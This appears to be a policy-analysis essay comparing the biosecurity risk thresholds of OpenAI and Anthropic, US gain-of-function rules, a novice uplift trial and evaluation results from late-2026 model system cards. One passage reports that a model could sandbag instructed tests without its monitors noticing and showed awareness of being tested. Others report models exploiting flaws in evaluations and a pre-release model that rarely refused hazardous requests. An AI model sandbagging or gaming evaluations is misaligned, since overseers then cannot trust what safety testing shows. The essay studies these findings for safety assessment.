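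The government describes the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The 2018 committee had recommended something similar, warning that lists of agents would not be enough to manage synthetic biology. The PEPP definition, however, already applied to any starting agent, listed or not. The larger change is that officials now classify the research and its possible consequences instead of the pathogen. That suits a funding agency, which has to decide before an experiment takes place, but it is less useful for judging a warning about a weapon, where the agent matters more than the research that produced it.

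As of early December 2026, the new system is still being set up. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent review of projects that could turn into it. "Could" here means that relevant experts expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The 2025 order's suspension of funding remains in force until the guidance and reviews are in place.

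The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences mostly exempts purely computational work. A researcher may use AI to design a new form of biological agent unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for monitoring AI without banning its use in hazardous biological projects. The exemption reflects the same view as the 2025 report, that a design becomes a biological threat only when someone makes it. Under the exemption, a model could become very good at designing enhanced or novel agents without anyone breaking the policy.

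### What "known", "enhanced" and "novel" can mean

An agent can be known in nature, known as a weapon or known to specialists. Many more agents are known in nature than have ever served as weapons. An agent from a secret state programme may be known only to a few specialists, as some of the Soviet Union's enhanced agents may have been. An agent's class can also change over time. Once scientists publish a description of an enhanced agent, it is both enhanced and known, and an attacker who copied it would not have to invent anything.

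Calling an agent "enhanced" requires a baseline for comparison. If someone restores a weakened laboratory strain to the full strength of its wild relatives, it becomes more dangerous than the laboratory strain but no more dangerous than the disease in nature. The word also doesn't indicate how large the change is, and the size of the change is a poor guide to the harm. In the earlier example of an attack that directly infects 100 people in a city of one million, tripling the reproduction number from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the expected number of cases from about 143 to 1,000. A smaller change, from 0.95 to 1.05, makes the agent transmissible and raises the expected number from 2,000 to about 94,000.

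"Novel" can mean new to nature, new as a weapon or lacking countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The 2018 committee used a strict version of the first meaning, calling a pathogen new if it combined parts from several organisms and was "not recognizable as primarily from one source", or if its parts had no near relative in nature. In medicine the word is much looser. When officials spoke of a "novel coronavirus" in 2020, they meant one that doctors had not seen before. AI companies' own definitions can differ from all of these.

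An imaginary virus shows how much depends on the choice. Scientists described virus X decades ago. Nobody has used it as a weapon, and no vaccine or treatment for it exists. Someone then alters it, raising its reproduction number from 0.5 to 0.6. It still can't sustain an outbreak, and an attack that directly infected 100 people would cause about 250 cases instead of 200.

| Definition | Does the altered virus X fit? |
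| --- | --- |
| Known: scientists have described it | The original does, but the altered version doesn't until someone describes it |
| Known: someone has used it as a weapon | No |
| Enhanced: more dangerous than the strain it came from | Yes |
| Enhanced: a PEPP under the 2024 policy | No, because it lacks pandemic potential |
| Enhanced: a product of dangerous gain-of-function research under the 2026 policy | Only if the research could have significant consequences for society |
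| Novel: not recognizable as coming mainly from one natural source | No |
| Novel: new as a weapon | Yes |
| Novel: no vaccine or treatment exists | Yes |

The claim that AI helped someone make "a novel agent" could therefore refer to virus X or to a pathogen unlike anything in nature. Virus X is far easier to make and far less dangerous than many people would expect from the word "novel". The public record contains no attack with an agent that was new to nature, so any such agent would also be new as a weapon. By the conjunction rule, a claim about agents that are new to nature can't be more probable than the same claim about agents that are new as weapons. It is probably much less probable, because agents that are new as weapons include ordinary natural pathogens that no attacker has ever used.

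Each meaning of "novel" also calls for different evidence. Scientists can compare genetic sequences to judge whether an agent is new to nature, although they may disagree about how close a relative has to be, as they do over the phages. Finding out whether an agent is new as a weapon requires searching historical records, some of which are secret. An agent that counts as novel because it lacks countermeasures can lose that status as soon as a regulator approves a vaccine. A speaker can avoid most of this confusion by replacing "novel" with a phrase such as "with no close natural relative" or "never used as a weapon", neither of which identifies a pathogen.

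## OpenAI's thresholds for known threats and a novel "CDC Class A" agent

OpenAI uses both "known" and "novel" to describe threats in its rules about when a model needs stronger safeguards. It uses the label "CDC Class A" to indicate how dangerous a novel threat would have to be, and this label is the least clear part of the rules.

### The 2023 and 2025 thresholds

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds, in December 2023. That version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), has only High and Critical, and it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list of risks that need more research.

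Most of the thresholds pair a kind of person with a kind of threat.

| Whom the model enables | Threat | Level in 2023 | Level in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An expert | Known | Medium | None |
| An expert | Novel | High | None, unless highly dangerous |
| An expert | Novel and highly dangerous | Critical | Critical |
| Someone with basic training | Known | High | High |
| Anyone, even without training | Known | Critical | High |
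| Nobody, because the model does the technical work itself | Any in 2023; regulated or novel in 2025 | Critical | Critical |

Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021.

A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" (a new means of attack). OpenAI's example is something comparable to "a novel CDC Class A biological agent". A model is also Critical if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and make a "regulated or novel" threat with no human intervention. "Regulated" presumably refers to official control lists such as the select agent list, which consists of known agents, so a Critical rating wouldn't by itself show that a model could help create anything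 new.

The expected harm also differs, with the High threshold mostly about the likelihood of attacks and the Critical threshold mostly about their severity. OpenAI associates High with more frequent terrorist attacks using known threats, and Critical with a new threat that could kill millions.

The 2025 version leaves two gaps that the 2023 version did not have. A model that helps experts with known threats no longer reaches any level, although OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium on that basis in 2024. The change is defensible because experts may already be able to make known threats without AI. A model that helps an expert develop a novel threat of moderate danger also reaches no level, whereas in 2023 it would have been High. This too makes some sense in a framework about "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars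 in damage. But the classification of a novel threat now depends entirely on whether it is "highly dangerous", and the CDC example is the only guidance on that.

The change also means that Critical is no longer a special case of High. In 2023, the High event was an expert developing any novel threat, and the Critical event was an expert developing a highly dangerous one, so Critical couldn't be more probable than High. The 2025 events involve different people and different threats, and neither is a special case of the other. A specialized design tool might reach Critical by helping experts even if it were of no use to a novice.

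OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model it rates High. For a model it rates Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and says it will halt development until it has specified them. A Critical rating doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and describes the protections OpenAI added before releasing it.

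### What "CDC Class A" could mean

The CDC's term is "Category A", not "Class A", and the category contains only known agents, so a "novel CDC Class A agent" can't literally exist. OpenAI presumably means a new agent so dangerous that the CDC would put it in Category A. That leaves open which features the new agent would have to share with the agents already in the category.

OpenAI's explanation of the label, given in brackets, is "high mortality, ease of transmission". High mortality fits the CDC's list well, but ease of transmission doesn't, because the CDC's staff gave half of the Category A entries a zero for person-to-person spread. The CDC's definition covers agents that are easily disseminated or transmitted, while OpenAI's explanation mentions only transmission.

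"Class A" in the threshold could therefore reasonably mean either the CDC's list, with all its criteria for inclusion, or a lethal agent that spreads easily between people.

| | If "Class A" means the CDC's list | If it means a lethal, contagious agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A novel agent resembling smallpox | Counts | Counts |
| A novel agent resembling anthrax | Counts | Doesn't count |
| A novel toxin as deadly as botulinum toxin | Counts | Doesn't count |
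| Likelihood that AI enables an expert to develop one | At least as high | No higher |
| Deaths from a small attack | Few or very many, depending on the agent | Potentially very many |
| Relevant evidence | Work on toxins, bacteria and viruses | Mainly work on viruses |

The order of the likelihoods follows from the conjunction rule. Every new agent that is both lethal and contagious would also belong with the CDC's Category A agents, but some that belong there would not be contagious.

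OpenAI's claim that such an agent could cause millions of deaths is much easier to justify if the agent is transmissible. An attack with a non-transmissible agent that kills half of the people it infects would have to infect two million people directly to kill one million. A transmissible agent with a reproduction number of 1.5 would infect about 58% of a population with no immunity and no response to the outbreak. If it killed only 2% of those infected, it could kill a million people in a country of 86 million, whether the attack directly infected a hundred people or a thousand.

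This doesn't completely rule out the CDC's list as the intended meaning. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill up to 3 million people, and OpenAI's "expert" could be working for a state with the means to carry one out. But such an attack would require industrial production, and the threshold concerns only whether someone can develop the agent. OpenAI also says that society would have few safeguards against the new threat, which suggests a contagious disease more than a poison.

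The meaning of "Class A" affects which evidence is relevant to the threshold. In 2025 the National Academies found that AI tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins but could not design a virus from scratch. If "Class A" means the CDC's list, progress in designing toxins could bring a model closer to Critical, although most newly designed toxins would presumably be far less deadly than botulinum toxin. If it means a contagious agent, that progress has almost no bearing on the threshold.

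Since OpenAI gives "Class A" only as an example, a non-transmissible agent could still be "highly dangerous" in some other way. This flexibility is useful because OpenAI can't foresee every threat, but it also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to apply. Two people who agree about what a model can do could still disagree about whether it is Critical.

The September 2026 system card describes the Critical threshold as concerning "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" and no longer gives the CDC example. This removes the misleading label, but the card doesn't otherwise show how dangerous the threat must be. The card also describes High as concerning "known severe threats", where the 2025 framework had only "known". The added word could exclude smaller attacks. The anthrax letters made 22 people ill, which is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so helping a novice repeat an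 attack of that size might satisfy the 2025 wording but not the 2026 one.

OpenAI could make the Critical threshold much clearer without helping an attacker. It could describe "a new agent that spreads easily between people and kills a large share of those it infects". If it also wants to cover new non-transmissible agents that could cause mass casualties, it could mention them separately.

### What a High rating claims

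In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach its High threshold in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that the company was more worried about people replicating threats that experts already knew well than about completely new ones. This matches the High threshold, which concerns known threats, and the history of biological attacks, none of which is known to have used a novel agent.

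OpenAI's own announcement, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), was broader. It warned that models could help people with minimal expertise "recreate biological threats" and help highly skilled people make bioweapons. A footnote defined High as enabling novices to create "biological or chemical threats", without the word "known". The omission makes little practical difference for novices, since a novice who could make a novel agent could almost certainly make some known one. It matters more for experts because they might use a model to go beyond known agents, a possibility that belongs with the Critical threshold.

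A month later, OpenAI gave the rating to ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk, and that this meant the model could enable novices to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said only that it had decided to treat the launch as High, even though it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

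A High rating is therefore often a precaution taken despite uncertainty, so it doesn't prove what the model can do. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model could substantially help novices, and that the harm would be serious if it did. Strong safeguards could be the right response, but a headline saying that the model can help novices would probably be false.

The rating also gives little indication of change over time. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High in July 2025, and its most capable public model was still rated High in November 2026. The level starts when OpenAI can't rule out that a model could help novices, and ends when a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Biological ability could increase greatly within that range without changing the rating.

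The words "biological or chemical" broaden the claim further. OpenAI gives one rating for both kinds of weapon, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for chemical threats. If virus tests are poor proxies for other weapons, as Hersman and Nelson argue, the rating is weaker evidence about chemicals and toxins than its title suggests.

### The trial with 153 novices

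The most direct public evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and assigned the 153 participants to work either with language models or with the internet alone. They kept the investigators from knowing who was in which group.

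The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce.

The size of the groups determines how large a benefit the trial could have missed. The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

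√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Here it comes to about 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the observed difference of −1.4 points, which gives a range from about −9 to +6. The formula is unreliable with so few successes, but a more careful method (Newcombe's) also puts the upper end at only about +7.

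An improvement of ten percentage points, the laboratory threshold that Righetti proposed, is therefore unlikely for the models and conditions in this trial. A smaller improvement could still be important. If 3% of novices could complete the work without AI and 6% could with it, AI would double the number of capable novices, but a trial of this size would probably not detect the difference.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was 69% against 55%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Participants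 with AI probably also got further through tasks they didn't finish.

The tasks were harmless, but together they modelled laboratory work with viruses. The closest agent class is known viruses, which the National Academies ranked among the greatest concerns in 2018. The trial is much weaker evidence about bacteria and toxins, which require different work. It also can't distinguish transmissible viruses from non-transmissible ones, because no task depended on how well a virus spreads. It provides almost no evidence about novel agents, since the participants followed established kinds of procedure and didn't invent anything.

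The trial's baseline also differs a little from OpenAI's. Participants without AI could use the internet of 2025, while OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If online resources improved between those years, the trial would slightly underestimate how much AI helps by OpenAI's definition.

The biggest limitation is that no trial of this kind has yet shown what novices can do in a laboratory with the much stronger models of late 2026.

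### Known threats and the latest models

OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge scientists gain from experience. It gave GPT-6 Astra four question-based tests of that knowledge and compared the results with "indicative" thresholds, all based on how well experts did.

| Subject of the test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
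| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds by that measure, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI said further studies of novices in laboratories might change that conclusion.

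The result for tacit knowledge depends on how one counts refusals. The scores on the 60-question test are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The model is below the threshold if refusals count as failures, but above it if they count as successes or are left out, in which case it answered 38 of 44 questions correctly (86%). OpenAI's conclusion therefore seems reasonable on this test, although its figure of 90% is an upper bound.

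The model passed three of the four tests, but OpenAI says that two of those three, on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures, may have become too easy to be informative, and that it is considering retiring them. Without them, the model would have one pass and one failure, which is narrower evidence for the rating.

Of the four tests, only the virology test concerns a particular group of agents, and none separates transmissible agents from non-transmissible ones or known agents from novel ones. The tests measure skills useful in many kinds of biology, most of it harmless, and OpenAI then judges whether those skills would help a novice make a known threat.

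That judgement is uncertain because high test scores have not always translated into laboratory success. OpenAI's o3 model outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting, yet in June 2025 OpenAI placed it below the High threshold, and the trial that summer found no significant benefit. Even when a model answers questions better than an expert, a novice may not know what to ask, may misunderstand the reply or may lack the manual skill to act on it. Newer models may be better at helping novices overcome these difficulties, but the four tests don't measure this.

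OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are rated High for biological and chemical capabilities, as GPT-6 Astra was. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found no sudden jump in biological abilities compared with earlier models. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's test of virology knowledge, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and almost three times the expert baseline of 21.6%. It also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular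 biology and highly specialized biology.

These percentages leave out questions that the model refused, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's adjusted scores. They also don't show how much help an ordinary user would get. The released model has safeguards that block many hazardous requests, and SecureBio measured its knowledge with some of them switched off.

SecureBio found one serious problem. An early version of the model, tested without OpenAI's separate filters, refused only 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous test, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, as the versions with full safeguards had done throughout. This matters for the known-agent claim because a threshold measures what a model is able to do, while the actual risk also depends on whether the model refuses harmful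 requests and whether the filters work. SecureBio therefore recommends using both refusals and filters, in case someone gets past one of them.

Models now have more knowledge than most experts about troubleshooting work with viruses, and mid-2025 models may have helped novices a little. No public laboratory result yet shows that AI enables novices to do work comparable to making a known threat, and none shows that current models don't.

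### Novel threats and the Critical threshold

OpenAI says that an expert trying to develop a highly dangerous novel threat would face several obstacles, including coming up with ideas and designing the pathogen. Its four current tests for the Critical threshold address design. In each test, a model has to predict the results of biological experiments. Three of the tests use unpublished data, so the model can't answer them from memory.

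| Kind of prediction | Threshold | Best GPT-6 Astra score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proteins, first test | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Proteins, second test | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Interactions between viruses and hosts | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

GPT-6 Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need to be treated as Critical. It scored about the same as its predecessor on the first protein test (0.528, compared with 0.529) and on the test of interactions between viruses and hosts (0.45, compared with 0.43). On the second protein test it scored 0.40, up from its predecessor's 0.30.

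The thresholds are provisional. OpenAI says that setting them is difficult for the three newer tests, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. An expert who considers 0.50 on the first protein test already worrying would reach a different conclusion from the same result. Passing the tests also wouldn't prove that a model could help develop a "Class A" agent in either sense. The tests involve harmless proteins, viruses that can't reproduce in the experiment and viruses that infect only bacteria, so OpenAI has to infer from them what a model could do with a dangerous pathogen.

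OpenAI has already had to replace two tests. In one, some versions of the model inferred how many answers were correct from the name of a computer setting. In the other, a computer model supplied the "right" answers, so an AI could score highly by learning to copy that model's mistakes. Because tests can change while the wording of a threshold stays the same, it is risky to compare a company's "not Critical" verdicts from different years.

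A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. This is evidence that the model can sandbag, but it doesn't show that it did so in the biology tests. Mowshowitz worries about this possibility with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. He saw small overall progress on the Critical-level biology tests and doubted that the new models belonged at Critical, but he was "not so confident that they don't".

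OpenAI also directly tested GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas for novel threats. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In a secure setting, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive information about existing and novel threats from a version of the model without biological safeguards. They concluded that the model was weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats and struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous.

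This suggests that novices won't easily get a plan for a novel agent from the model, but it is weaker evidence that experts would gain little from it. The two experts who tested it deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. The Critical threshold concerns an expert, who could ask precise questions, recognize a promising answer and supply the missing ideas. Two people's opinions are also a small sample, and outsiders can't examine the evidence behind them.

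The version of Critical in which a model works alone has been tested even less. Turner describes an exploratory exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms, lasting the equivalent of several weeks. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for the exercise. A good result would need careful interpretation because the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few terrorists are likely to have.

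The difference between the two thresholds could matter most for a specialized model. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind series is for research in the life sciences, so many of its users are the experts whom the Critical threshold describes. OpenAI said that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 exceeded its general-purpose counterpart in beneficial biological work, and rated it High but below Critical. That rating doesn't automatically carry over to the newer GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, lists the same four design tests that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, and includes trust-based access among the model's safeguards. Restricting access is a sensible precaution because the people most able to use such a model for a novel threat would look much like the scientists it is meant for.

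## Anthropic's thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also separates existing weapons from new ones, but has rewritten the dividing line several times. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since 2026 it has promised to delay only under certain conditions, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

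### From one threshold to two

In October 2024 Anthropic set a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. The threshold specified people's technical background but no class of agent or minimum amount of harm, so a model that helped a graduate poison one person with a toxin would arguably have reached it.

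Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared what attackers could do with full access to a model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. The main text required help with obtaining *and* deploying a weapon, while an appendix required help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. Any model that met the main text's version would therefore also meet the appendix's. Anthropic applied the threshold using a more specific list of worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes but not with the public.

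Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (effective 31 March 2025) had already added a second threshold, for models that could substantially strengthen the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The policy's three examples were designing novel weapons, speeding up existing processes and greatly reducing technical barriers, so a model could have crossed this threshold through work on known agents alone. In practice, Anthropic asked whether a model could raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state programme.

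The present split dates from February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left nuclear and radiological weapons out of these thresholds and divided the rest into non-novel and novel weapons. Anthropic's system cards call the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The February definition of CB-2 covered significant help with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, given to attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The word "novel" appeared only in the heading. Without the heading, the definition covered any weapon with that much destructive potential, including one that used a known agent.

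| Date | First threshold | Second threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Helps people with basic technical backgrounds; any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | None |
| March 2025 | Unchanged | Strengthens state programmes; novel or existing weapons |
| February 2026 | Helps the same people; non-novel chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Helps expert-backed teams; novel weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
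| May 2026 | Unchanged | Replaces scarce expertise for a well-resourced team; novel weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |

In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, Anthropic conceded that on a "very literal reading" of CB-2's February wording, this model and many others already gave attackers significant help, because they made people more productive in general. The company said this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the policy. It did so on 26 May, saying the new wording was meant to track the threat of concern more closely (Anthropic, 2026).

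The record only partly supports the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote its threshold to suit a model that had met the old one on a plain reading. Anthropic publicly announced its intention to change the threshold before doing so, and the new wording resembles the 2025 test about teams of new PhDs. The rewrite also reduced the required harm from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it, which by the conjunction rule could only make the threshold easier to reach. The required help changed from "significant help" to replacing an expert, which is much harder. This second change probably mattered more, since it removed the reading on which many models had already crossed the threshold.

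### Version 3.4, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the May wording. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". These people are close to what the field calls novices. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly", and its documents differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic.

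The policy uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the plain meaning, and its examples are threats to human existence and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law, under which a single incident can count as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage. Its system cards apply CB-1 under both documents. An anthrax attack eleven times as deadly as the 2001 letters would kill 55 people, which is catastrophic under the legal framework but almost certainly not under the policy. CB-1 therefore covers many possible attacks with non-transmissible agents if the legal definition governs it, but few if the policy's definition does.

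CB-2 is much more specific, mostly because of four footnotes.

| Question | Answer in version 3.4 |
| --- | --- |
| What must the model do? | Functionally substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons |
| Who uses it? | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading universities |
| Whom does it replace? | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, for example one of hundreds |
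| How much must the team achieve? | The whole project, from designing the agent to deploying it |
| What is the comparison? | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| How much harm? | Potentially as much as COVID-19, or more |

The team Anthropic describes is richer and better trained than the lone attacker in Righetti's model, but it need not belong to a state. Anthropic says it means teams that actual attackers could realistically assemble. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and a trained virologist, would have come fairly close to fitting this description.

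Anthropic gives a rough number for how scarce the expertise must be by suggesting "hundreds" of specialists. A model that could replace only the kind of expert found in every large university would not reach CB-2. But nobody keeps a register of who could do such work, so experts have to estimate whether hundreds or thousands of people have a given skill.

The definition also assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier. Danzig's view of Aum Shinrikyo, that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, suggests that practical skill may matter as much as expert advice. Requiring the whole project to be completed partly addresses this, because a team that receives excellent advice but fails in the laboratory does not meet the definition. This requirement also makes the threshold much harder to test, since nobody can ethically carry out such a project.

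Anthropic's 2023 baseline is two years later than OpenAI's and includes early chatbots, so the same model will tend to show slightly less uplift by Anthropic's measure than by OpenAI's.

### Which cases fall between the thresholds

Novelty is only one of the conditions in CB-2, so a case involving the same agent can fall outside the threshold if the attacker or the possible number of deaths is different.

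| What a model enables | CB-1 | CB-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A graduate without specialist experience uses a known agent that could kill thousands | Probably | No |
| The same graduate uses a known toxin that could kill five people | No | No |
| A well-funded team of PhDs uses a known agent that could cause a pandemic | Only if the model also helps people with basic training | Probably not |
| The same team develops a new toxin that could kill 500 people | No | No |
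| The same team develops a new agent that could do as much damage as COVID-19, which otherwise required a leading specialist | No | Yes |

The most important gap in version 3.4 concerns trained teams working with known agents. A model that helped only such teams, and only with known agents, would probably reach neither threshold. The 2025 threshold for state programmes would have covered some of these cases, because it included accelerating existing processes. OpenAI left a similar gap when it dropped its level for experts and known threats, and the same defence applies. The gap may seldom matter for a general-purpose model, since one that helps trained teams with known agents will usually help beginners too.

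The new toxin that could kill 500 people falls outside both thresholds because it is novel but would do far less damage than COVID-19. A headline that a model "cannot help make novel weapons" would therefore overstate a finding that the model is below CB-2. That finding covers only novel weapons that could cause a global disaster, and only projects that would otherwise need a top specialist.

Anthropic doesn't say that the agent in CB-2 must be transmissible, but the comparison with COVID-19 suggests it. The official death toll of COVID-19 is about seven million, more than twice the highest estimate for a large anthrax attack on Washington. A transmissible agent is much more likely to cause that many deaths, as it is for the millions of deaths in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

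Two details suggest that CB-2 isn't a threshold for transmissible agents alone. It covers chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person, and the footnote refers to "consequences" rather than deaths, so enormous economic damage might be enough. Anthropic seems to have noticed that the comparison is awkward for chemical weapons. When experts examined Mythos Preview, they considered biological events well beyond COVID-19, but chemical events worse than the deadliest terrorist attacks, with more than 3,000 casualties. These scales differ by several orders of magnitude, although both fall under the same threshold.

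Despite these doubts, COVID-19 is a better reference point than OpenAI's "CDC Class A" because people know roughly what COVID-19 did, whereas "Class A" has two plausible meanings. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold also differs from OpenAI's Critical threshold in that it concerns a model that replaces an expert rather than one that enables an expert. A model that helped the world's best specialists do something new, but was of little use without them, might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

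### Where an enhanced agent falls

Neither threshold mentions enhanced agents, which could fall under either. An altered version of a known virus could count as non-novel because it is still mostly that virus, or as novel because it did not exist before. The phrase "novel development" of weapons in the definition might even cover a new way of turning an unaltered agent into a weapon.

Anthropic's system cards suggest that it usually groups enhanced agents with novel ones. In April, Anthropic explained that skill in designing biological sequences matters for CB-2 because it could contribute both to enhancing pathogens and to designing new toxins. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the company asked some of its scientific fellows to try to design "a novel or enhanced agent" capable of mass harm. However, it listed that exercise as relevant to both known and novel weapons, so the cards don't clearly show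 how it classifies enhanced agents.

The rest of the CB-2 definition sorts these cases more usefully, by required expertise and potential damage. An enhanced agent poses the danger CB-2 describes if making it would normally require one of a few hundred specialists and it could do as much damage as COVID-19, whatever the agent is called. If a recent PhD could make the change unaided, the model has not substituted for scarce expertise. This fits the National Academies' view that agents gradually become harder to make as they depart from nature. But it means that whether an agent meets the definition depends mostly on the expertise required to make it, and little on whether it counts as "novel".

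### The determinations of 2026

Anthropic tested several models against these thresholds in 2026. For each model, it either treated CB-1 as reached or applied the same safeguards, and it judged that none had crossed CB-2.

| Model | Date of system card | CB-1 | CB-2 | How sure Anthropic was about CB-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Uncertain, safeguards applied | Not crossed | Uncertain how much the model might speed up existing experts |
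| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Treated as reached | Not crossed | "Much less clear" than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Treated as reached | Not crossed | "Some uncertainty" |

The April verdict used the old definition of CB-2 and the later ones used the new definition, so the three verdicts in the column don't use the same threshold. Anthropic also treated Opus 5, released in July, as CB-1 but not CB-2. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) also treats that model as reaching CB-1. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

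For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insight like that of a world-leading expert. Anthropic had decided to treat CB-2 as a serious possibility if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top score. None did, and the median was 2. If a third of all such experts would have given a 4, the chance that none of twelve did would be (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. If the experts judged independently, this is good evidence that the true share was below a third. However, the ratings measure experts' impressions, because nobody built anything in the exercise.

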